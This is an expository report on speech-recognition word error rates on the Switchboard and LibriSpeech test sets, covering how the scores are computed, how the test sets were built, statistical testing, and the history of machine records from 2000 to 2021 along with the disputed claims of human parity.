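# Word error rates on Switchboard and LibriSpeech, and when machines reached human-level transcription

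## How transcription errors are counted, and what the two test sets contain

In automatic speech recognition, a computer converts speech into text. Research groups have compared their recognisers on shared sets of recordings for about three decades. The two sets used most often in English are Switchboard, which contains telephone conversations between strangers, and LibriSpeech, which contains recordings of volunteers reading books aloud. The usual score is the word error rate (WER), roughly the share of words that a recogniser gets wrong. The WER has fallen to a few per cent on both sets.

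People make transcription errors too, so a machine's WER can be compared with theirs. "Human parity" here means a machine WER equal to or below a human baseline, which is the WER of human transcribers measured on the same test set under a stated procedure. In 2016, researchers at Microsoft reported that their system had reached human performance on the standard Switchboard test. A few months later, an IBM team had professional transcribers work through the same recordings for *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017). These transcribers made fewer errors than Microsoft's had, and the IBM team concluded that machines had not yet reached parity. The two groups reached different conclusions because their human baselines differed. A date for human-level transcription is therefore meaningful only for a given test set, human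 baseline and set of scoring rules.

### Aligning and counting

Scoring starts from a reference transcript, the human-made text that a test set treats as correct. A program lines the recogniser's output up with the reference and counts the words substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I). If the reference has N words, then

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Take "i think it was a good idea" as the reference, and suppose that a recogniser outputs "i think it is good idea uh".

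| Reference | i | think | it | was | a | good | idea | – |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | i | think | it | is | – | good | idea | uh |
| Error | | | | S | D | | | I |

Three errors on seven reference words give a WER of 3/7, or 42.9%.

The table looks obvious to a reader, but a program has to find it. Comparing the two texts position by position would give four substitutions, because everything after the missing "a" has moved up one place. The standard scoring tool, sclite, comes from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It puts a price on each operation (0 for a match, 3 for an insertion or a deletion, 4 for a substitution) and looks for the cheapest alignment. Write c(i, j) for the lowest cost of aligning the first i words of the reference with the first j words of the output. Then

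$$c(i,j) = \min \begin{cases} c(i-1,\,j-1) + 0 \text{ or } 4 & \text{(match or substitution)} \\ c(i-1,\,j) + 3 & \text{(deletion)} \\ c(i,\,j-1) + 3 & \text{(insertion)} \end{cases}$$

The program fills a grid with these values, starting from two empty texts. The last cell holds the total penalty, and the program recovers the alignment by tracing back through the choices that led there. In the example, the total is 4 + 3 + 3 = 10, compared with 16 for the four substitutions. The penalties are used only to choose the alignment, and every error counts as one in the WER.

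Two alignments can tie, as here, where a program could also delete "was" and pair "a" with "is" for the same total penalty of 10. The WER stays the same, but a list of a system's most frequent errors depends slightly on how the software breaks such ties. In unusual cases, the penalties favour an alignment with more errors than necessary, because three deletions and three insertions (six errors) add up to 18, while five substitutions add up to 20.

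WER can exceed 100%, because N counts only the words in the reference and the output can be any length. If the recogniser had produced fifteen wrong words for the seven-word sentence, it would have made seven substitutions and eight insertions, for a WER of 15/7, or 214%. Because WER includes insertions, subtracting it from 100% does not give the share of reference words that a system got right. In the telephone evaluation reported by NIST (2000), Cambridge University's main entry got 77.1% of the reference words right but had a WER of 25.4%, made up of 15.2% substitutions, 7.7% deletions and 2.5% insertions.

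The measure also treats all words alike. Dropping "a" from the example costs exactly as much as dropping "good" would.

### Which differences count as errors

Speakers use filled pauses such as "uh" and "um" to keep their turn, and listeners use backchannels such as "uh-huh" to signal attention. Most people don't want either in a transcript. If the scorer ignores "uh", the example has two errors and a WER of 2/7, or 28.6%, which is a third lower than before with the same recogniser.

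Text normalisation is the set of rules researchers apply before scoring so that differences of spelling or style do not count as errors. NIST's *The 1997 Hub-5NE Evaluation Plan* (1997), which governed the Arabic, German, Mandarin and Spanish counterpart of the English telephone test, has a typical set. Under the plan, all hesitation sounds in the reference become a single token. A recogniser that outputs any hesitation sound at that point is correct, and one that outputs nothing is not penalised. If it outputs some other word there, that counts as a substitution. Word fragments, foreign words and words that the transcriber could only guess at get similar treatment. All of these stay in the total word count, the denominator of the error rate, even when the recogniser omits them.

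As worded, this rule covers only hesitations in the reference. An "uh" that only the recogniser produces still counts as an insertion, so the example sentence would stay at 42.9%. To get 28.6%, the scorer has to remove hesitations from both texts. Two laboratories that both "handle" filled pauses can therefore report different error rates.

Under the plan, scorers also expand contractions into their full forms in both the reference and the system's transcript. They count a wrong homophone, such as "to" for "too", as an error, and they exclude stretches where both people talk at once. For words that can't be settled by listening, NIST's sclite accepts alternatives in the reference, so "what are" and "what're" can both be right, and a transcriber can mark a mumbled "the" as optional.

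Small choices like these change scores enough to matter later in this report. In *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription*, Mansfield, Ng and colleagues (2021) rescored machine transcripts that Microsoft researchers had already scored on the Switchboard test. They got a WER of 6.9%, up from 6.1%. They could not reproduce the older figure because the older paper did not describe its text cleaning in detail. One difference they identified was that they left contractions as single words, which cut the reference from about 21,400 words to 20,200. With the same number of errors, the shorter reference would raise the WER from 6.1% to only about 6.5%, so other choices presumably contributed.

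### Telephone calls between strangers and relatives

Texas Instruments collected Switchboard with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Godfrey and Holliman (1993), in *Switchboard-1 Release 2*, date the collection to 1990–91 and describe about 2,400 calls among 543 speakers from all over the United States, some 260 hours in total. (The sample call in the user's manual bears the date 8 May 1992, so some of the recording ran later.)

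*SWITCHBOARD*, the Linguistic Data Consortium's manual, describes how the calls were recorded. A volunteer dialled a free number and keyed in a personal code. A computer called the "Robotoperator" read out a topic, such as whether something was seriously wrong with the public schools. It then phoned other volunteers until it reached one who was free and had agreed to discuss that topic. The two could chat unrecorded until the first caller pressed a key. Recording then ran for at most ten minutes in the earlier calls and five in the later ones. Most participants received five dollars a call. No two people spoke together more than once, and nobody got the same topic twice.

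The speech in Switchboard is spontaneous, but the speakers are polite strangers talking about a set subject. Most are well educated; the manual lists 485 of 542 as having a college education or more. Court reporters produced about half of the transcripts, and temporary staff produced the rest. In the opening turns of the sample conversation, which is about air quality in Dallas, the two speakers say "uh" four times and "uh-huh" once, and make several false starts. Filled pauses are a large part of what a recogniser has to handle in this kind of speech.

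Researchers train on those 2,400 calls and test on a separate set, Hub5'00, from NIST's 2000 evaluation. According to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *2000 HUB5 English Evaluation Speech* (2002), it contains 20 previously unreleased Switchboard calls and 20 calls between friends and relatives from a second collection, CallHome. *Data Collection Efforts in the United States* adds that each CallHome subject took part in only one call and talked about whatever they liked. The package holds about 11 hours of audio, but much less of it is scored. Saon and colleagues give 2.1 hours and 21,400 words for the Switchboard part, and 1.6 hours and 21,600 words for the CallHome part, with 40 speakers in each.

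When a paper reports a "Switchboard" result without saying more, it nearly always means the Switchboard part alone. That part is easier than the CallHome part because strangers speak more formally than relatives do, and because the usual training recordings resemble it far more closely. The test calls were new in 2000, but 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard part also appear in the training data.

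Two training sets recur in the literature, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing which one the system was trained on. The "300-hour" set is the released Switchboard collection, of which Saon and colleagues used 262 hours. The "2,000-hour" set adds 1,698 hours from Fisher, a later collection of similar calls, and often a little from CallHome (15 hours in their case). With the same architecture and training objective, the extra speech lowered the WER of one of their networks on the Switchboard part from 11.4% to 9.2%.

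### Volunteers reading books

Panayotov, Chen and colleagues (*Librispeech*, 2015) built LibriSpeech from LibriVox, a project in which volunteers record books that are out of copyright. They aligned each recording with its printed text, mostly from Project Gutenberg, and cut the audio into segments. The corpus contains about 1,000 hours of speech, sampled 16,000 times a second, compared with 8,000 for the telephone recordings. To keep speakers in the test sets out of the training set, they excluded dramatic readings with several voices and used software to find chapters in which the reader changed.

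LibriSpeech's reference transcripts come from the books being read aloud. Readers have little reason to say "uh", so most of the rules about hesitations, fragments and overlapping talk don't apply.

LibriSpeech has an easier test set, test-clean, and a harder one, test-other. Panayotov and colleagues sorted the speakers automatically. They ran a recogniser trained on people reading the *Wall Street Journal* aloud over the whole collection and ranked the speakers by its WER on each. They split the ranking roughly in the middle, labelling the low-WER half "clean" and the high-WER half "other". For test-clean, they drew 20 men and 20 women at random from the clean half. For test-other, they deliberately chose harder speakers, drawing at random from the third quartile of the ranking, which excludes the quarter with the highest WERs.

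"Other" therefore means speech on which one newspaper-trained recogniser made many mistakes. Poor recording quality and accents far from standard American English both make a speaker more likely to be placed in that group. The procedure did not measure how hard the recordings are for people to understand, and a listener from Glasgow or Delhi might well rank the same readers differently.

| Test set | Speech | Length scored | Speakers | Reference words |
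|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub5'00, Switchboard part | Strangers on an assigned topic, by telephone | 2.1 hours | 40 | 21,400 |
| Hub5'00, CallHome part | Friends and relatives, by telephone | 1.6 hours | 40 | 21,600 |
| LibriSpeech test-clean | Audiobooks, low-WER readers | 5.4 hours | 40 | roughly 50,000 |
| LibriSpeech test-other | Audiobooks, higher-WER readers | 5.1 hours | 33 | roughly 50,000 |

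The last two word counts are estimates from the average speaking rate in the training set, which has about 10 million words in 960 hours.

### The parts of a recogniser

For most of the period in question a recogniser had two main parts, and the literature on both test sets refers to them constantly. The acoustic model scores how well a sequence of words fits the sound. The language model scores how probable the sequence is as English, whatever the sound. The recogniser searches for the word sequence w that does best on both counts for a recording x:

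$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_{w} \big[ \log p(x \mid w) + \lambda \log p(w) \big]$$

Here λ sets the weight of the language model, and researchers tune it on separate development recordings. "To", "too" and "two" sound the same, so the acoustic model cannot tell them apart, but the language model can because "too late" is more common than "two late". A language model needs only text, which is inexpensive to collect. OpenSLR's *LibriSpeech language models, vocabulary and G2P models* supplies the text of 14,500 public-domain books, or roughly 800 million words, about 80 times as many as in the transcripts of the training audio.

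Newer systems are end-to-end, meaning that one neural network converts sound to text and learns from recordings paired with their transcripts. In a common design, the network predicts the next piece of a word from the audio and the words it has already produced. It therefore also learns much about which words tend to follow which. This knowledge forms an internal language model that nobody can cleanly separate from the rest of the network. Many groups now report scores without a separate language model.

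Adding an external language model can still help, at least on LibriSpeech, which has a large stock of book text. Zeineldeen, Zeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate*, trained an end-to-end network on the LibriSpeech recordings. Its average WER on test-other and the matching development set was 5.00% alone and 3.88% with an external language model. They then restricted the network to 0.3 seconds of sound at a time, which is too short for most words. The WER rose to 40.83%, and the external language model brought it down to 18.05%. With so little context, the network could learn hardly anything about word order, and the external model made up for part of that.

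### How much of a small gap is chance

On the Switchboard part, a difference of 0.1 percentage points is 21 words. The human baselines that Mansfield and colleagues cite for it range from 5.1% to 5.9%, a difference of about 170 words out of 21,400. Another 20 telephone calls of the same kind might not have put two scores this close in the same order.

A rough answer comes from treating each reference word as an independent draw with a fixed chance of error. At a WER of 5.9% the standard error is then

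$$\sqrt{\frac{0.059 \times 0.941}{21{,}400}} \approx 0.0016$$

or 0.16 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from about 5.6% to 6.2%. On this calculation alone, a score of 5.8% and a score of 5.9% are indistinguishable. The LibriSpeech sets are larger, and at a WER of 2% the same formula gives about 0.06 points.

These figures are too optimistic, because the words are not independent. Errors come in runs. Mansfield and colleagues mention a recogniser that wrote "jazz exercise" for "jazzercise", a single mistake that counts as a substitution plus an insertion. Errors also cluster by speaker, which is a bigger problem, because mumbling or an accent that is rare in the training data affects every sentence a person says.

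The standard error can also be estimated by treating each speaker, rather than each word, as a sample. Each of the 40 speakers contributes about 535 words. If words were independent and all speakers equally hard to transcribe, the 40 individual error rates would have a standard deviation of about one point, and dividing by √40 gives the same 0.16 as above. If speakers differ, so that their rates have a standard deviation of three points (an illustrative figure), the standard error of the overall WER rises to 3/√40, or 0.47 points. A gap of half a point is then about one standard error, and recording more speech from the same 40 people would not reduce that error much. The two people on a call also share a topic, so the number of independent samples may be closer to 20. LibriSpeech has the same weakness, with only 40 readers in test-clean and 33 in test-other.

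Comparing two systems is easier than measuring one of them, provided both transcribe the same recordings. A mumbling speaker raises both scores and largely drops out of the difference. This is the reason for paired tests. Gillick and Cox (1989), in *Some statistical issues in the comparison of speech recognition algorithms*, described two. McNemar's test looks at the items that one system got right and the other got wrong, and asks whether these split evenly. It needs independent errors, which suits a recogniser of single isolated words. For connected speech they recommended a matched-pairs test. The tester cuts the recordings into n segments, far enough apart that an error in one does not spill over into the next, and for each segment subtracts one system's error count from the other's. If the differences have mean d and standard deviation s, then

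$$z = \frac{d}{s / \sqrt{n}}$$

and a value beyond about 2 in either direction is hard to put down to chance. Runs of errors inside a segment do no harm, since each segment enters as a single number.

Mansfield and colleagues ran tests of this sort on a human and a machine transcript of Hub5'00. On the Switchboard part, the WER was 7.0% for the human and 6.9% for the machine. On the CallHome part, it was 14.0% for the human and 12.9% for the machine. Neither the matched-pairs test nor a Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of the differences, showed a significant difference, although the 1.1-point difference on CallHome amounts to more than 200 words. A sign test, which counts only which transcript had fewer errors in each utterance, not how many fewer, did favour the machine, so the choice of test can matter when the margins are this small.

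Pairing does not remove every effect of the speaker. One system may handle a particular accent better than another, and then the differences in their errors cluster by speaker. The ordinary bootstrap estimates the spread of a WER difference by repeatedly drawing utterances at random from the test set, with replacement, and recomputing the difference. In *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, Liu and Peng (2019) pointed out that this fails when errors on the same speaker's utterances are correlated. They drew whole blocks instead, such as all of a speaker's utterances, and showed that this estimates the variance of a WER difference correctly under mild conditions. *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) extends the method to test sets with no record of which utterances belong together, by inferring the blocks first.

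All these methods treat the two transcripts as fixed. That is reasonable when the comparison is between two particular machines. But a human transcript is used to represent human ability in general, so the choice of transcriber adds uncertainty that resampling speakers cannot capture. Saon and colleagues tested three professional transcribers on the Switchboard part, whose error rates were 5.1%, 5.2% and 5.6% after a fourth had checked their work.

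## Machine scores on Switchboard from the 1990s to the last records

The first published attempt to recognise the words in Switchboard calls, in 1993, had a WER of around 78%. *Automatic Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech* (Hain, Woodland and colleagues, 2003) cites this figure but adds that the 1993 group mainly wanted to identify speakers and topics, and trained on only a small portion of the collection. The figure is therefore a poor baseline for measuring later progress.

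Regular evaluations began after a trial round in late 1994. In April 1995 the best system had a WER of 43%, or 50% without adapting to each speaker, according to ISIP, a speech laboratory at Mississippi State University. *Learning string edit distance*, a paper on comparing strings, gives error rates for the technology of summer 1996 of above 45% on Switchboard and below 5% on read speech. In autumn 1997 the lowest WERs were 35.1% on calls from Switchboard-2, a later collection, and 53.7% on CallHome.

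These scores can't be compared directly with the later ones, because the recordings changed from one evaluation to the next. For *New Features in the CU-HTK System for Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech*, Hain, Woodland and colleagues at Cambridge University ran their March 2000 recogniser on the test calls of both 1998 and 2000. Its WER was 35.0% on the older set and 25.4% on the newer one. They suggest that the newer Switchboard calls had fewer disfluencies and less noise. Their 1998 recogniser had scored 39.5% on the 1998 calls, so better software accounts for only 4.5 of the 14 points between that score and the 25.4% of 2000.

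### The evaluation of March 2000

From here on, scores refer to Hub5'00, and paired scores give the Switchboard part first and the CallHome part second. Cambridge won the evaluation with 19.3%/31.4%, an average of 25.4%. The other main entries with scores for both parts together in NIST (2000) were AT&T at 29.0%, BBN at 29.1%, Dragon at 30.0% (with its 1998 system), SRI at 30.2% and Mississippi State at 49.1%. NIST also merged the sites' outputs into one transcript, which scored 25.1%, hardly better than Cambridge alone.

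Sundaram, Ganapathiraju and colleagues reported that Mississippi State's system had a word error rate of 43.4% on the Switchboard part of the test and 54.8% on the rest. They had built a public-domain system and trained it on 80 hours of speech, compared with Cambridge's 265. On the same Switchboard calls in the same month, it made more than twice as many errors as the best entry, a gap that a curve of records doesn't show.

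Recognisers of this period treated a word as a chain of speech sounds, and each sound as a few successive states. The system reduced the audio to a short list of numbers about a hundred times a second. Each state had a mixture of Gaussians (a weighted sum of bell curves), which gave the likelihood of those numbers. Cambridge ran its models over the test calls several times, using the output of one pass to adapt the next to the speaker. On the Switchboard part of the test, the first rough pass had a WER of 31.7%. Better models and a larger vocabulary brought it to 25.5%, and speaker adaptation with a smoother language model lowered it to 22.9%. The best single branch reached 20.3%, and combining four outputs gave the final 19.3%.

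### The slow 2000s

*CU-HTK April 2002 Switchboard system* (Woodland, Evermann and colleagues, 2002) reports 18.3% for Cambridge's 2001 system on the same Switchboard calls and 16.4% for the 2002 system, whose best single branch scored 17.2%. By then the group was using these calls as development data, so the figures probably understate the error a little. The 2002 system scored 19.8% on the Switchboard calls in the official 2002 test.

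Progress came through small improvements. In the 2003 report, Hain and colleagues report gains on the Switchboard calls in half of their development set. A better transformation of the sound features cut the WER from 24.2% to 22.2%, and a training method that penalised wrongly recognised speech sounds cut it further to 19.3%. The researchers warn that such gains rarely add up in a full system. Their full system took about 320 times the length of a recording to transcribe it.

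Tripling the training data from 20 hours lowered the WER by more than four points, but tripling it again lowered it by only 1.6. The first gain probably overstates the effect of adding data, because half of that test came from CallHome and the smallest training set contained no CallHome speech.

NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* page lists official tests of English telephone speech in 2002, 2003 and 2004. From 2005 the series covered only meetings. IBM's winning entry in 2004 had a WER of 15.2% on that year's calls rather than on Hub5'00.

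Microsoft's best Gaussian-mixture system, a later example of the old technology, was trained on 2,000 hours of speech and adapted to each speaker over several passes. It scored 17.1% on the Switchboard part, whereas Cambridge had scored 16.4% in 2002 with 282 hours. The comparison is loose because Cambridge had combined six outputs, but seven times as much speech had clearly not brought a large improvement.

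### Deep networks replace the Gaussians

The breakthrough came from Microsoft, where Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, kept the chain of states but replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a neural network. Neural networks work much better than Gaussian mixtures on long input, such as several consecutive slices of sound.

The network had seven hidden layers of 2,048 units each. For a slice of sound x and its neighbours, it estimated the probability of each of 9,304 states s. The search needs the reverse quantity, the likelihood of the sound given the state. By Bayes' rule

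$$\log p(x \mid s) = \log P(s \mid x) - \log P(s) + \log p(x)$$

and the last term is the same for every state, so the recogniser can ignore it. Researchers had tried this in the early 1990s with one or two hidden layers and far fewer output states.

On Fisher calls from the 2003 evaluation, the WER fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. In a short paper with the same title, Yu, Seide and Li (2012) also report that it fell from 23.6% to 16.1% on the Switchboard part of Hub5'00. Both figures are for one pass, without speaker adaptation, after training on 309 hours. A network with the same number of parameters in a single hidden layer, rather than several, had a WER five points higher.

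Record scores alone don't show this advance. The network's 16.1% was only slightly better than Cambridge's figure from nine years earlier, but Cambridge had needed six passes and system combination. The network needed only one pass and used a simple set-up that other groups could then improve.

### IBM's systems of 2015 and 2016

IBM lowered the WER to 8.0%/14.1%, as Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015) report in *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*. They say other groups were getting 12–14% on the Switchboard part with fairly simple networks. IBM trained convolutional and recurrent networks on 1,975 hours of speech (the "2,000-hour" set). A convolutional network slides small filters across a picture of the sound's frequencies over time, while a recurrent network carries information forward from one slice of sound to the next. The two make somewhat different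 mistakes, so IBM joined them into one larger network and trained it further.

A year later, Saon, Sercu and colleagues (2016) reported a score of 6.6%/12.2% in *The IBM 2016 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, using the same training speech. They combined three networks by adding their scores for each slice of sound before the search for words. One was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that learns what information to keep and what to discard.

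| Step | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single network, small language model | 9.9 / 16.3 | 9.0 / 15.1 |
| Networks merged | 9.3 / 15.6 | 8.6 / 14.4 |
| Larger n-gram language model | 8.8 / 15.3 | 7.6 / 13.7 |
| Class-based language model added | 8.4 / 14.3 | 7.0 / 12.6 |
| Neural language model added | 8.0 / 14.1 | 6.6 / 12.2 |

(WER in per cent, Switchboard part / CallHome part. An n-gram model predicts a word from the few words before it.)

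Most of the improvement within the 2016 system came from the language-model steps, which lowered the Switchboard error rate by 2.0 points. Merging the networks lowered it by 0.4 points. One of the language-model steps also raised the vocabulary from about 30,000 to 85,000 words. A wider search and a different way of splitting text into words accounted for 0.1 to 0.2 of the 2.0 points.

### Inside Microsoft's 2016 recogniser

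Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) made the first parity claim in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*. Their system scored 5.8%/11.0%, compared with the 5.9%/11.3% they measured for professional transcribers. They used NIST's scoring protocol, which treats hesitation words as optional, so they deleted these words from the recogniser's output before scoring.

**Acoustic models.** Every 10 milliseconds, the system measured the energy of the sound in 40 frequency bands. Three convolutional designs processed windows of 41 or 61 time slices, about half a second of sound. VGG had 14 layers with weights. ResNet had 49, with shortcuts that carried a layer's input past it. LACE had 22 and learned which slices in its window to weight most heavily. The fourth design, BLSTM, was a six-layer LSTM that processed the speech forwards and backwards. In most versions, each network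 distinguished among 9,000 states.

To help train the BLSTMs, Xiong and colleagues arranged the 512 activations between layers as a 16-by-32 image and penalised sharp differences between neighbouring points. In an early version, this "spatial smoothing" lowered the WER from 9.9%/21.4% to 9.3%/19.2%.

For each side of a conversation, the system computed an i-vector, a list of 100 numbers that summarises the speaker's voice. The BLSTMs received the i-vector with every slice of sound. The convolutional networks took a grid of frequency and time as input, and the i-vector's numbers don't correspond to positions in that grid, so the system used them to shift the activations of each layer instead.

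**Sequence training.** The networks first learned to label individual slices correctly. But a recogniser has to get whole word sequences right, so a second round of training maximised

$$\sum_{(w,x)} \log \frac{P(w)\,P(x \mid w)}{\sum_{w'} P(w')\,P(x \mid w')}$$

where x is a training recording, w its correct word sequence, and w′ runs over all competing sequences. This value rises when the correct sequence becomes more probable relative to its rivals. Older systems, including Cambridge's in 2000, approximated the denominator with a stored graph of likely rivals for each recording. Microsoft summed over every sequence that a small language model of speech sounds allowed, which is simpler to organise and ran quickly on graphics processors.

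| Early versions | Simple deep network | ResNet | BLSTM | LACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 13.4 / 21.9 | 11.1 / 17.5 | 10.3 / 17.3 | 10.4 / 16.9 |
| With speaker vectors | 11.5 / 20.1 | 10.0 / 16.6 | 9.9 / 17.6 | 9.3 / 16.4 |
| With sequence training as well | 10.2 / 17.9 | 8.6 / 15.2 | 8.9 / 16.3 | 8.5 / 15.2 |

(WER in per cent, Switchboard part / CallHome part. The simple deep network served only for comparison.)

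Speaker vectors helped everywhere except for the BLSTM on CallHome, where the WER rose slightly. Sequence training helped every network on both parts.

Searching all possible sentences with a large neural language model would have taken too long, so the system made a first pass with a modest n-gram model and kept the 500 best candidate transcripts for each stretch of speech. It then rescored and reordered them using a much larger n-gram model and several neural ones.

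With the ResNet, the large n-gram language model alone gave a WER of 8.6% on the Switchboard part. Adding a recurrent language model trained on telephone transcripts lowered this to 7.6%, and first training that model on web text lowered it to 7.4%. A second hidden layer made no difference. Averaging two such models gave 7.3%. Models that predict each word from the words after it lowered the WER to 6.9%, and replacing the simpler recurrent models with LSTMs lowered it to 6.6%.

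Rescoring can only choose among the 500 candidates, so its accuracy depends on whether they contain the right words. Xiong and colleagues picked the candidate closest to the reference each time and got error rates of 2.7%/4.9%, so the list was not what was limiting the system's accuracy.

The system combined the results of several acoustic models, each of which produced its own rescored list. It aligned the lists into a row of slots, each with competing words and their probabilities, and chose the most probable word in every slot. The researchers chose the models by starting with the best one and adding others as long as the WER fell on Switchboard calls from the 2002 evaluation. Before this search, they combined four BLSTMs with equal weights and treated them as one system.

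| Acoustic model | N-gram model only | With LSTM language models |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet trained on 300 hours | 10.0 / 19.2 | 7.7 / 17.0 |
| ResNet | 8.6 / 14.8 | 6.6 / 12.5 |
| VGG | 9.1 / 15.7 | 7.1 / 13.2 |
| LACE | 8.4 / 15.0 | 6.7 / 13.0 |
| Best BLSTM | 8.3 / 14.9 | 6.7 / 13.0 |
| VGG and ResNet, scores merged | 8.4 / 14.5 | 6.4 / 12.2 |
| Four BLSTMs combined | 7.3 / 13.2 | 6.0 / 11.6 |
| Full combination | 7.3 / 13.0 | 5.8 / 11.0 |

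(WER in per cent, Switchboard part / CallHome part; all rows but the first used 2,000 hours.)

The subsystems' word error rates on the Switchboard part range from 6.4%, for two merged networks, to 7.7%, for a single network trained on 300 hours of data. Single networks trained on the full data range from 6.6% to 7.1%. The best of them matched the score that IBM had reached earlier that year with three merged networks.

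Combining networks lowered the error rate by another 0.8 points. No single network matched the transcribers' 5.9%, and neither did the four BLSTMs together. The full combination beat them by 0.1 points, so the parity claim depended on combining networks. It depended even more on the neural language models, without which the full combination scored 7.3%.

### Two more records in 2017

IBM responded with 5.5%/10.3%, again from three merged networks. Saon and colleagues replaced the VGG network with a ResNet and used two LSTMs. They trained one LSTM to keep as little information about the speaker as possible in its internal signals, by training it to increase the error of a small second network that reconstructed the speaker's i-vector from those signals. This lowered the error rate only slightly, from 7.7%/13.8% to 7.6%/13.6% with an n-gram language model. The other LSTM received two different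 representations of the same sound, which lowered the error rate to 7.2%/12.7%. They had first credited this gain to a more elaborate end-to-end model, then found that the extra input alone produced it.

eWeek's *Microsoft Speech Recognition Tech Sets New Record* (2017) reported that Microsoft's Xuedong Huang announced a 5.1% word error rate on the Switchboard part on 20 August 2017, equalling IBM's best human transcriber. Both eWeek and Microsoft's own announcement give 5.9% for the company's 2016 system. The 5.8% figure comes from Xiong and colleagues' February 2017 revision of their technical report.

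### End-to-end systems and the 300-hour result

The next records came from end-to-end systems with attention. An encoder turns the audio into a series of vectors. Before writing each word piece, a decoder computes how much weight to give every vector. These systems need no pronunciation dictionary or separate chain of states.

In *Single headed attention based sequence-to-sequence model…*, Tüske, Saon and colleagues (2020) got 6.4%/12.5% from a single model trained on 300 hours of speech. Many researchers had believed that such models needed at least a thousand hours to be competitive. The team got this result by keeping the model from memorising its training calls. They sped recordings up or slowed them down, mixed in noise, and switched parts of the network off at random. The most effective method was SpecAugment, which blanks out random blocks of time and frequency in the training audio.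 When they left it out, the WER without an external language model rose from 7.6%/14.6% to 9.1%/17.3%.

A single model with 660 million parameters, trained on 2,000 hours of speech, reached word error rates of 4.7% on Switchboard and 7.8% on CallHome. Without its external language model, it scored 4.8% and 8.0%, which would still have been a record. The improvement over IBM's merged networks of 2017, which had scored 10.3% on CallHome, was larger on CallHome than on Switchboard.

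A year later, in *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*, Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury (2021) changed several things at once and tested most of the changes on the 300-hour set.

| Set-up (300 hours of speech, external language model) | Switchboard part | CallHome part |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoder, trained with the older optimiser | 6.4 | 13.2 |
| Same, with the AdamW optimiser | 6.1 | 12.6 |
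| Same, with speaker vectors | 6.0 | 12.4 |
| Conformer encoder, without speaker vectors | 5.8 | 12.0 |
| Same, with internal language model subtracted | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| Same, with a transformer language model | 5.6 | 11.2 |
| Three models combined, two language models | 5.0 | 10.0 |

With the new optimiser, the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training, a model of 57 million parameters did better than the 280-million-parameter model of the year before. The conformer combines convolution with self-attention, which lets the model use information from the whole utterance when it processes each moment.

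The subtraction needs more explanation. The network already contains an internal language model, so when an external one joins in, the search counts the probability of the word sequence twice. Tüske and colleagues estimated the internal part with a separate model trained on the same transcripts, and took it out:

$$\log p_{\text{net}}(w \mid x) \;-\; \lambda_1 \log p_{\text{int}}(w) \;+\; \lambda_2 \log p_{\text{ext}}(w)$$

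The weights λ are search settings and were tuned on Hub5'00 itself. With 2,000 hours of training data, the subtraction gave no improvement because the network and the external language model had learned from the same text.

The best single model trained on 2,000 hours was a conformer, with word error rates of 4.5%/7.3%. A combination of two large LSTM models and two models with conformer encoders reached 4.3%/6.8%, the record.

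Tüske and colleagues also observed that their best 300-hour result matched those of combined 2,000-hour systems from a few years before. Their 5.0%/10.0% is lower than the 5.5%/10.3% of IBM's 2017 system, which was trained on nearly seven times as much speech. The 300-hour score also came from combining models, and the best single model in that comparison scored 5.5%/11.2%.

The "300 hours" counts only the audio. The external language models learned from 24 million words of Switchboard and Fisher text, roughly the transcript of the full 2,000 hours. Without them, a combination of three 300-hour models scored 6.1%/11.9%. Better methods made up for most of the missing audio, as long as the extra text remained. They made up for less of it on the Switchboard calls of the 2003 evaluation, where the 300-hour combination scored 10.8% and the 2,000-hour combination 7.2%.

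### The series, and what became of the test

| Year | System | Training speech (hours) | Best single model | Merged or combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Mississippi State | 80 | 43.4 / 54.8 | – |
| 2000 | Cambridge | 265 | 20.3 / 32.6 | 19.3 / 31.4 |
| 2001 | Cambridge | – | 19.8 / – | 18.3 / – |
| 2002 | Cambridge | 282 | 17.2 / – | 16.4 / – |
| 2011–12 | Microsoft, first deep network | 309 | 16.1 / – | – |
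| 2015 | IBM | 1,975 | – | 8.0 / 14.1 |
| 2016 | IBM | 1,975 | – | 6.6 / 12.2 |
| 2016 | Microsoft | 2,000 | 6.6 / 12.5 | 5.8 / 11.0 |
| 2017 | IBM | 1,975 | – | 5.5 / 10.3 |
| 2017 | Microsoft | – | – | 5.1 / – |
| 2020 | IBM | 300 | 6.4 / 12.5 | – |
| 2020 | IBM | 2,000 | 4.7 / 7.8 | – |
| 2021 | IBM | 300 | 5.5 / 11.2 | 5.0 / 10.0 |
| 2021 | IBM | 2,000 | 4.5 / 7.3 | 4.3 / 6.8 |

(WER in per cent on Hub5'00, Switchboard part / CallHome part. IBM's single networks of 2015 and 2016 have no entry because IBM tested them only with a smaller language model.)

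One score column lists single models and the other lists combined systems, so scores from different columns aren't directly comparable. Combining models lowered Microsoft's 2016 error rate on the Switchboard part by 0.8 points, removing an eighth of the remaining errors. In IBM's last system, it lowered the rate by 0.2 points. A curve that switches between the columns makes some years look better than they were. The single-model error rate fell from Microsoft's 6.6% in 2016 to IBM's 4.7% in 2020, a larger drop than the one between the combined-system records of 2016 and 2017.

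IBM's 4.3% was still the best published result in June 2022, according to *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022). It is unclear whether anyone has since gone lower under the same scoring rules. Faria and colleagues measured error rates below 5% for commercial systems, but they used a corrected reference transcript and different scoring rules, so those scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

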